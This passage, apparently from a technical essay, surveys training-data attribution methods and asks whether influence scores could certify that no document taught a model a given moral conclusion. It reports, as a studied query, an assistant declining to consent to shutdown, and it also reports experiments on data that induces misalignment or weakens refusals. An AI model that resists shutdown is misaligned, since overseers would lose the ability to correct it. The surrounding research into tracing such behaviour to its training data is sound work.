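More data will not remove this error, because it comes from the structure EK-FAC assumes. If documents on moral residue affect one layer and documents on apology affect another, and the answer depends on both, EK-FAC leaves out the curvature that links the two layers. Grosse and colleagues note that its directions may be wrong even within a layer, because it finds them by treating the tokens of a text as independent. They also computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. They acknowledge that leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, probably misses some influence.

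It is unknown how much all this matters for a certificate, because Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response and not against retraining, which would have taken too much compute. On that test, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and took far less time. Both beat a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

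In one of their queries, an assistant declined to consent to being shut down. The most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they are leaving, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Across eight queries, no single text changed the log-probability of the answer by more than 1, and changes above 0.1 were rare. So even documents that contributed to an answer normally have low scores.

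Grosse and colleagues also found that texts had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. "An apology is what the hospital owes to those who lost its lottery" reverses this order, so it might score near zero. If models really fail to learn from text in this order, the low score is correct, but if the approximation is at fault, the score misses a source. The researchers also set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they could not say whether the cause was an error or a real effect. Leaving out such texts is acceptable when searching for sources, but not when trying to show that a conclusion has no source in the data.

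### Compressing gradients and sampling documents

Once the auditor has the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, scoring each document requires only that document's gradient and a dot product. Scoring a whole corpus still takes about as much compute as pretraining the model again. Grosse and colleagues shared this computation among many queries by compressing the query gradients, with a negligible loss of accuracy, and processing them together.

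Another option is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from billions of numbers to a few thousand. The compressed gradients are small enough to store and reuse, as the method TRAK does. The projection preserves dot products on average but adds noise. For two gradients of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where k is the number of dimensions kept. With k = 4,096 that is about 0.016, so a document with a true similarity of 0.03 could score zero. The noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and an auditor can reduce it by averaging over several projections. It is also easy to quantify, so it is less of a problem for a certificate than the structural errors of EK-FAC.

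The last shortcut is to score fewer documents. Grosse and colleagues tried a word-based search that kept the 10,000 texts sharing the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this search misses texts related to the query only at an abstract level. They also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered texts of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This avoids the bias towards shared words, but they think they probably missed texts with more influence than any they found.

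### Bayesian influence functions

It is possible to avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, make many small random changes to the finished parameters, favouring changes that keep the training loss low, and record the loss on each document and the value of the query every time. With the sign used above, the estimated effect of removing z is the covariance

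$$\Delta q \approx \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(L(z,\theta),\,q(\theta)\bigr)$$

If versions of the model that predict an essay badly also tend to have a lower margin for the apology, the covariance between the essay's loss and the margin is negative, and the essay counts as support. The method works even where the loss is flat and applies to every type of layer.

On image classifiers, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. Their sampler has settings that control how far the parameters can move, and nobody yet knows how to choose them well.

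This method is attractive for a certificate because its sampling error shrinks as the number of samples grows. With 2,000 independent samples, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.022, so an auditor could put an upper limit on a score estimated at zero. In practice, successive samples resemble each other, so the error is larger. Each sample also requires running the model on every document. This takes about a third of the compute of training on them, so 2,000 samples over a whole corpus would take several hundred times the compute of the original training. The method also shares the main weakness of the proximal Bregman response. Because the parameters stay close to those of the finished model, it describes how that model responds to small changes, which may differ from what another training run would have produced.

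### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods work from the training run itself. If the model reads document z at step t of a run with T steps, and the update rule is plain gradient descent, the effect of leaving the document out of that step is approximately

$$\Delta q \approx \eta_t\,\nabla q(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The document's gradient is now computed at the step when the model trained on it, and ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. The product in brackets carries the resulting change to the weights through the later steps, where Hₖ is the Hessian for the batch of documents at step k and I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.001, each later step removes 0.1% of the document's remaining effect. After 1,000 steps 37% of the effect remains, and after 10,000 steps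 almost none remains.

Ordinary influence functions cannot represent this because, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, they give two copies of a document the same score wherever the copies appear in training. In the formula above, an early document on a subject loses influence if many similar ones follow, since the model would have learned the same thing from them. In a 410-million-parameter language model, average influence was high very briefly at the start, low through a long middle stretch, and higher again towards the end. A low score for a document from the middle of training may therefore mean only that later documents taught the model the same thing.

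The full calculation needs the state of the model at every step, which is too much to store for a large model. SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. They used six saved copies of the model, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as ordinary influence functions. In tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, it predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods. It can also give a pretraining document a score that takes later fine-tuning into account, whereas an ordinary influence function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both sets of data. The approximation is poor if the model changes quickly within a segment, and using more segments takes more computation.

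In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, then work backwards through the whole training run, reconstructing each state as needed. To test this, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the model's actual losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model during fine-tuning, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also the right size, which an auditor needs to compare them with ε.

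Much of the old fragility therefore came from poor approximations to the derivative, and a first-order estimate can work well for small removals. Accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a first-order estimate ignores curvature, which matters more for larger changes. Each query costs three to five times as much as training the model, so one query on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to changes in the data, and standard procedures often don't. One remedy is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but then it cannot score the documents used in those steps.

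*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) examines where the remaining errors come from. Most trajectory-based methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving single examples out of single steps. The figures below are rank correlations with that effect.

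| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

After this correction, most of the error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Pretraining generally uses higher learning rates than fine-tuning and runs for much longer, so scores would be less reliable in an audit of pretraining, and least reliable for early documents. Deng and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error in the parameters. An auditor could use the formula to mark the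 documents whose low scores are least reliable.

These correlations are well below those for MAGIC, but the tests differ. Ilyas and Engstrom removed many examples at once and chose training procedures that respond smoothly to changes in the data. Deng and colleagues tested individual examples, which is closer to what an auditor would need to test to rule out a single essay.

### Influence that changes sign

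A document can make a conclusion more likely at one stage of training and less likely at another. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improves its predictions for "sparrow". When it later learns to separate mammals from birds, "dog" makes those predictions worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and tracked the loss over time. When they removed examples only for short periods, the effect was greatest if the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence.

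They found similar reversals in the Pythia language models, using Bayesian influence functions at different points in training. Very early, text with opening brackets helped the models predict closing brackets, and vice versa. Soon afterwards, as the models learned to tell the two apart, text with one kind of bracket began to interfere with predicting the other. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the small network because it includes no comparison with retrained models.

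Advice columns could follow this pattern in the lottery case. Early in training, they might teach the model that people say sorry when someone is disappointed, which raises the margin for the apology by 0.3. Later, once the model can distinguish regret from wrongdoing, the same columns might lower the margin by 0.3, because real apologies in them mostly follow wrongdoing. A trajectory-based score that sums these effects over the whole run would be zero.

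Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may still correctly estimate the document's overall effect. If so, the columns pass the single-removal test, even though they shaped the model's idea of an apology. Separate scores for each stage of training would show the two opposing effects, but computing them requires copies of the model saved throughout training, which the auditor would have to get from the developer.

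## Checking the scores against retrained models

An influence score predicts how a model would change if it were retrained without a particular document. Checking the score requires doing this leave-one-out retraining. Retraining for every document would take too much compute, so researchers do it for a sample of documents or on a much smaller model, and see how closely the scores match the measured changes. Even this is difficult, because two training runs on exactly the same data produce different models.

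### Learning effects from many training runs

Retraining can also supply the scores in the first place. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, ignore gradients and treat training as a black box. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from a list of which examples were in its training set. Building one takes five steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
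2. Train a model on that subset from scratch and record the query.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the query from the documents present.
5. Train on some fresh subsets and compare the predictions with the results.

For a subset S′, the linear function is

$$\hat q(S') = b + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i \in S']$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if document zᵢ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including that document.

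An invented corpus shows what the weights mean. Suppose only three documents affect the apology: an essay on moral residue and the two copies of the blog comment, one on its original site and one on a mirror. Someone trains a model on each of the eight possible combinations of these documents and records each model's margin.

| Copies of the comment present | Margin without the essay | Margin with the essay |
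|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Original only | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mirror only | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a complete set of combinations like this, the best-fitting weight for a document is the average margin with it minus the average margin without it. The essay's weight is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4, and each copy of the comment gets 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A leave-one-out test would show no effect for either copy, but the datamodel gives each one weight because it is also fitted to runs in which the other was missing. It correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the margin by 1.0, though it wrongly predicts that removing just one lowers it by 0.5.

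This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If the comment appeared on ten sites and a coin toss decided whether each copy was included, any one copy would matter only when the other nine were missing, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Its weight would be about 0.002, and the ten weights would add up to about 0.02 instead of 1.0.

Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers. They trained 300,000 of them on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training pictures and recorded the margin by which each classifier preferred the correct label. On new random halves, the margins predicted by the datamodels had a correlation above 0.99 with the true averages. The datamodels also worked for removals quite unlike random halves. When the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen pictures, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation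 of 0.98.

One of their experiments is a warning to anyone who looks for influential documents and finds none. They searched for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make the classifier mislabel a given test picture. Using datamodels, they found that removing 40 pictures was enough for a fifth of the test pictures. With the best alternative method, they had to remove more than 600 to get the same result. An auditor who used that method would have judged many of these predictions far more robust than they were.

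Datamodels are awkward to use for a certificate because their fitting procedure sets many weights to exactly zero. It does this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty is needed to avoid fitting noise. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 classifiers gave worse predictions than those fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty. But the penalty also builds in the assumption that a prediction depends on only a few training examples. A weight of zero may therefore mean that a document has no effect, or that its effect was too small to overcome the penalty.

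Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so training all 300,000 took about 59 processor-days, and the same classifiers were used for every query. A full training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model costs $2.75 million. If training on half the data costs half as much, 300,000 runs would cost about $410 billion. They would also have to cover billions of documents instead of 50,000 pictures.

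### The linear datamodeling score

If nobody can afford to fit a datamodel, a few hundred runs on a small model can still test scores that come from somewhere else. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual test, the linear datamodeling score. It assumes that effects add up, so the prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the documents in it. Let τᵢ be the score of document i, with its sign set so that a positive score means the document raises the query, and let S₁ to Sₘ be random subsets. The linear datamodeling score is

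$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\bigl\{q(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

where ρ is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the order that retraining does, and about 0 if they do no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of each training set, trained five models on each half and averaged their outputs to reduce noise. They calculated the score separately for 2,000 test examples and reported the mean.

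TRAK, the method being tested, replaces the trained network with a linear approximation, shrinks the gradients by random projection, and applies a standard formula for the effect of dropping one example from a logistic regression. It then averages the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. On image and text classifiers, it did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. Setting small scores to zero makes sense for prediction, but an auditor who wants to know how small a score is should leave that step out.

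A high linear datamodeling score does not mean that a method rarely misses a source. Suppose 10,000 documents each raise or lower the margin by 0.001, while one essay raises it by 0.01. A method scores the 10,000 perfectly and gives the essay zero. If a coin toss decides whether each document goes into a subset, the correlation between the predicted and true margins is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001^2}{10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.995$$

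The rank correlation is nearly as high, even though the method has missed the essay, which has ten times the effect of any other document in the corpus. The correlation barely drops because each subset contains thousands of documents, whose combined effect is much larger than the essay's. Averaging over thousands of queries also hides failures, since a method could do well on most of them and badly on the apology. And because the test depends only on order, multiplying every score by 1,000 would leave the result unchanged, so the test cannot show whether a score is below ε.

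### Testing single documents

The largest recent demonstration relied on a weaker check. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. LoRIF is an influence-function method that stores a compressed gradient for every example. It writes each layer's gradient, a large table of numbers, as the product of two thin tables, and keeps only the main directions of the curvature. Preparing the stored gradients took 186 to 200 hours on two processors, depending on the settings. LoRIF could then score all the examples against 1,000 queries in 4 to 14 minutes.

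Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on many subsets was impractical, so Li and colleagues used a tail-patch test. They took the 48 highest-scoring examples for a query, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The better LoRIF setting scored 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same type. The test is a reasonable way to compare methods for finding sources, but it leaves out the low-scoring examples, which a certificate depends on.

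They did test single removals on a much smaller model, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They fixed a training set of 1,024 short texts and chose 50 of them at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data, they trained one model on all the texts and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen texts, for a total of 2,550 runs. They measured how each removal changed the loss on 487 other texts, averaged over the seeds. The mean rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

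This is the right kind of experiment for an auditor because it removed a random sample of texts, not just the highest-scoring ones. Its results also show that the scores are far from supporting a certificate. If scores and effects both follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.40 means that the method orders about 64% of document pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores could be somewhat better than this figure suggests, because some noise may remain in the measured effects after averaging over 50 seeds.

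In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 232,585 texts, then retrained it without the texts that had the highest or lowest scores. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Removing the 128 highest-scoring texts for a query raised its perplexity by 0.87 on average. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the data, texts whose scores indicated that they did harm, reduced perplexity by 4.2. The experiment covered only ten queries, and deleting data also shortened the training. The scores are still clearly informative at the two extremes, but a certificate concerns the documents in between, whose scores are close to zero.

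### When the same data give different models

Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the documents into random batches. If a model retrained without a document responds differently to the query, the difference could therefore come from the removal or from a different set of random choices.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often random choices in training outweigh the effect of removing an image. They used small training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could retrain without each image in turn. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they compared models trained with and without the training image and calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect. When the starting parameters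 varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. Most of the effects were therefore indistinguishable from noise, even though each image was a far larger share of its training set than any document is of a language model's corpus.

Fixing the starting parameters and varying only the batches reduced the average to 0.025 for the digits, but only to 0.49 for CIFAR-10. Larger networks were noisier. On the digits, with the starting parameters fixed, the average was 0.79 for a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kind of layers as a language model. The noise was probably worse than all these figures suggest, because the test counted each pair of models, one from each group, as a separate observation, even though many pairs shared a model.

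One scoring method, which compares the directions of two gradients, gave very consistent results from run to run even where the true effects were mostly noise. On the digits, its average p-value was 0.003, while the average for the true effects was 0.33. An auditor who gets the same low score with several seeds therefore learns little about its accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose true effect is large compared with the noise. This is good advice for someone tracing a prediction to a source, but an auditor can't follow it, because a document with little or no effect won't stand out from the noise.

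The same noise makes it hard to tell whether a scoring method works, and it may partly explain the early failure of influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that even perfect predictions of the average effect would correlate poorly with the result of a single noisy run. They think leave-one-out retraining is a valid target but takes a great many runs to measure.

They also disagree with the usual way of handling the noise. Park and colleagues average over several models because they think the training data cannot explain differences that come only from the seed. That is true of any one difference, but the data do affect how large such differences tend to be. For example, removing one essay splits the runs between probabilities of 0.02 and 0.38 while the average stays at 0.20.

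In general, if q is the value of the query in a given run and δ is the change that removing the document makes in that run, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(q+\delta) = \operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\delta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(q,\delta)$$

The changes can average zero across runs and still widen the spread, especially when the value rises in runs where it was already high and falls in runs where it was low. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such effects by training several models on the full data, shifting each one by its own influence estimate, and comparing the shifted models with the originals. On handwritten digits, they used this method to pick training images whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the prediction. These were not the same images that most affected the mean.

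They note that the linear datamodeling score tests only predictions of the mean, and they suggest versions that test predictions of other properties of the distribution, such as its variance. An auditor who wants to test both kinds of prediction should keep the scores from each run separate, because averaging them first would give such an essay a score of zero.

### How many runs one document needs

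An invented calculation gives an idea of the number of runs. Suppose the margin for the apology varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing the essay really lowers it by 0.05. The auditor trains one group of models with the essay and another without it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of runs in each group is

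$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1}{0.0025} \approx 6{,}300$$

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is now the effect to be detected, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for a 5% level and 80% power. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the 12,600 runs would cost about $35 billion, to test one document. Because the effect is squared, halving it would quadruple the number of runs.

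Pairing the runs helps a great deal. For each seed, the auditor trains two models with the same starting parameters and the same order of data, one with the essay and one without, and looks at the difference between them. Much of the noise is common to both and cancels. If r is the correlation between the two margins across seeds, the number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx 6{,}300\,(1-r)$$

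The auditor needs about 630 pairs if the correlation between paired runs is 0.9, and only 63 if it is 0.99. Li and colleagues paired their runs in this way. When they deleted a text, they left its batch with seven texts instead of eight, because moving later texts up to fill the gap would have changed every batch after it. Pairing helps less if the two runs diverge despite this, which may happen in long training because a small early difference has time to grow.

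Finding no significant effect does not support a certificate, because a test with too few runs will usually find none. The auditor has to show that the effect is smaller than ε. If ε is 0.05, the true effect is exactly zero and the runs are unpaired, the auditor needs about 6,900 runs in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. That is slightly more than the number needed to detect an effect of 0.05. With 50 pairs and a correlation of 0.9, an estimate of exactly zero would still be compatible with an effect of about 0.1 in either direction.

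### Deleting examples and rewriting them

If the effect of deleting one document is too small to measure, the auditor can delete many high-scoring documents together and retrain. If the scores are accurate, this should have a clearly larger effect than deleting the same number at random, but in fine-tuning experiments it often does not.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove certain habits by deleting the examples responsible. Two of the habits were citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism and presenting both sides of an issue. They ranked the examples with influence functions, with methods based on the model's activations, and by having another language model read them. For almost every habit, deleting the top-ranked 10% worked no better than deleting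 examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

The methods had some success in another test, where Rosser and Lee used a mixture of 6,000 harmless examples and 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice that made the model misbehave more widely. Before any deletion, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. After the researchers deleted the 6,000 examples that the language model rated worst, none were. Deleting examples by influence score left 12.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 13.9% for random deletion.

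They suspect that the model had acquired most of the habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brought them out. Their evidence is that training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, though some were weaker. The same could be true of a moral conclusion. If the model learned in pretraining that lottery losers are owed an apology, every fine-tuning example might have a negligible effect. A certificate limited to fine-tuning would then be correct but would leave out the real source.

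Another possible explanation is that the scores pick out the right examples but deletion is a weak way to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their main target was the habit of declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage the habit most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers to teach the habit or its opposite.

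Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no steady trend. Rewriting the examples shifted the habit in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did. The researchers found a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives that model's scores on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

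| Change to the selected examples | Examples scored as most helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less damage than deleting random ones, and giving them more weight made the model slightly less safe. Influence scores also weren't consistently much better than random selection for choosing which examples to rewrite. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage (a drop from 0.792 to 0.346) as rewriting the selected ones (a drop to 0.334).

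Luo and colleagues conclude that the selected examples may be important even if deleting them has little effect. They distinguish the small local effect that an influence function estimates from an example's wider potential to change behaviour, and they want researchers to evaluate attribution methods by the kind of change they intend to make. That is sensible for a developer who wants to change a model, but for an auditor the relevant change is deletion, because a certificate is a claim about what the model would have concluded without certain documents. Rewriting an essay on moral residue to argue that lottery losers are owed nothing might well change the model's answer, but it would not show what the model had learned from the original essay.

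These results therefore count against using such scores for a certificate. If deleting the highest-scoring examples has no more effect than deleting random ones, there is little reason to believe that the lowest-scoring examples matter less. More accurate scores might do better, since both studies used the EK-FAC approximation for their influence functions, and the exact calculation in MAGIC predicted the effects of removing random fine-tuning data very accurately. The choice of query may also partly explain the results. Luo and colleagues scored examples by their effect on the log-probability of 300 model answers but judged the retrained models by how often they declined to answer, and the log-probability of those answers can change without changing how often a model declines.

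## Counting the known sources that the scores miss

A certificate is wrong if a document taught the model its conclusion and the auditor's method gave that document a low score. A method's miss rate is the share of true sources to which it gives low scores. If 20 documents taught a model that a hospital owes lottery losers an apology, and the method gives 12 of them low scores, the miss rate is 60%. Researchers have tests with known or recognisable sources for grammar and facts, but there is much less evidence on moral conclusions.

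### Taking a grammatical pattern out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues came closest to knowing the sources, because they removed them and checked what the model no longer learned. They used up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed English text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they removed every sentence they could find that contained the pattern. They then trained two GPT-2-type models from the same starting parameters, one on the whole corpus and one without those sentences.

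They tested both models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and kept the pairs that only the full model got right. On those pairs, the full model had presumably learned its preference from the sentences they had set aside. They then scored a sample of five million training sentences for their influence on the preference, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. The table gives the results for the largest corpus.

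| Pattern, with a right and a wrong example | Accuracy, whole corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Share of the top ten with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", "There are all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| "Which" questions ("Which girls ran?", "Which ran girls?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
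| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", "The boy hurt herself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% |

The last column shows K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of the EK-FAC approximation. K-FAC did best of the three gradient methods on every pattern, but about seven of its ten highest-scoring sentences for a reflexive contained no reflexive. BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, got all ten right because it only had to match "himself". It did about as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions and worse on the other two patterns.

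Some of the apparent errors come from the test itself. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and shuffled the data separately for each one, so chance alone would change some answers. On reflexives, 354 of the 1,000 pairs went from right to wrong when the sentences were missing, but 103 went from wrong to right. Their filters also missed some sentences. In samples checked by hand, the filters caught 78% of the quantifier sentences and 62% of the "which" questions, so some high-scoring sentences that counted as errors may have contained the pattern.

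Most of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model connect "boy" with masculine pronouns. For "anymore" and similar words, some high-scoring sentences had a negative but no such word, or such a word but no negative. These sentences may be real sources of another kind. Sindlinger and colleagues judged their relevance by inspection and did not retrain the model without them, so the experiment cannot show which sentences helped the model learn the pattern and which merely resemble the query.

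The scores seem to depend heavily on resemblance to the query. When a high-scoring sentence contained a reflexive, it was the same one as in the query 96.3% of the time, so sentences with "herself" rarely ranked highly for a query about "himself". For reflexives and "which" questions, the top ten contained only slightly more sentences with the pattern on pairs where the full model had learned from the missing sentences than on the other pairs. If the same is true of scores for moral conclusions, a text that teaches the idea behind the apology in different words could easily rank too low for anyone to read it.

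### Why a good top ten says little about misses

The last column of the table measures precision, the share of high-scoring documents that are true sources. A certificate depends on recall, the share of true sources that score highly, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Precision can be high even when recall is very low. Suppose 1,000 sentences taught a model to use quantifiers after "there". If 85% of the top ten are among them, the top ten includes only 8 or 9 of the 1,000, or less than 1%. The other 990 or so might rank just below the top ten or be scattered through the ranking of the whole corpus, and precision would be the same either way.

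In the opposite case, the model learned its view about apologies from a single blog comment. A perfect method would rank that comment first, but the precision of its top ten would be only 10%.

Sindlinger and colleagues also report average scores, which tell an auditor a little more about the sentences outside the top ten. For most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, sentences with the pattern had a positive average score, higher than that of the rest of the corpus. The exceptions included reflexives scored with K-FAC. Such exceptions bear more directly on a certificate than the low precision does, because if known sources don't stand out even on average, the auditor cannot choose a threshold that includes them without also including much of the corpus.

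### Facts that survived the loss of their sources

The same researchers ran the experiment on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and selected 3,221 facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. For each known fact, they removed every sentence they could find with both names. If either name occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they removed all of those sentences too. This removed 2.3 million sentences, 1.2% of the corpus.

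Training without the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model knew 659 of the facts, and the model trained without those sentences still knew 398 of them, along with 158 that the full model did not know. With a different corpus, the model kept 61 of 113 facts.

The retrained model could still draw on its data for these facts. The filter missed some forms of the names, and it left very common names such as "France" in the corpus wherever they appeared alone. A model can also guess based on which answers are common. Some of the gains came from removing competing answers. For example, "Prague" had less competition as the capital of the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" was mostly gone from the corpus.

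An auditor who ran the whole-set removal test on one of the 398 surviving facts would conclude that the model had not learned it from the sentences that state it. That may be correct, but it would not show that the model had reached the fact independently, because other text in the corpus could have supplied it. The conclusion in the lottery case might likewise survive the removal of everything the auditor recognised as relevant.

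For the 261 facts that the model did lose, the scores were poor at finding the supporting sentences. With the best method, TrackStar, at most 26% of the top-ten sentences contained both names on one corpus, and at most 35% on the other. With K-FAC, 66% of the top-ten sentences on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 22%, including some of the same sentences, were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on the common practice of rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

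### Looking for the answer among 500 documents

The models in that experiment had at most 356 million parameters. Ruis and colleagues report comparable figures for much larger models, though they knew less about the sources. For each of 40 factual questions, they searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of their sample, for one containing the answer. They found candidates with keywords and a separate language model, then checked them by hand.

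| Questions | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: answer found in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical: answer found in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The figures in the first row, 45% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one, are only a rough guide to how often the scores miss a known source. Ruis and colleagues chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a model that gives a wrong answer may have learned little from a document with the right one. They report answers ranked outside the top 500 only for the mathematical questions, so some of the missing factual answers may not have been in the sample at all. They also think the larger model's figure is higher because its questions were more obscure, such as one asking when the Beinecke Library opened.

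Those problems make the miss rate look higher than it is, but the counting method makes it look lower. A question counted as a success if one document with the answer ranked high enough, however many others ranked too low. For the smaller model, the researchers found answers 30 times across 22 questions.

For the mathematical questions, by contrast, documents containing a reasoning step, such as the result of 7 − 4, were often in the sample but ranked low, while text about the method ranked high. For questions about the slope of a line, documents explaining how to find it, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that scored high for one slope question also tended to score high for the others. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation.

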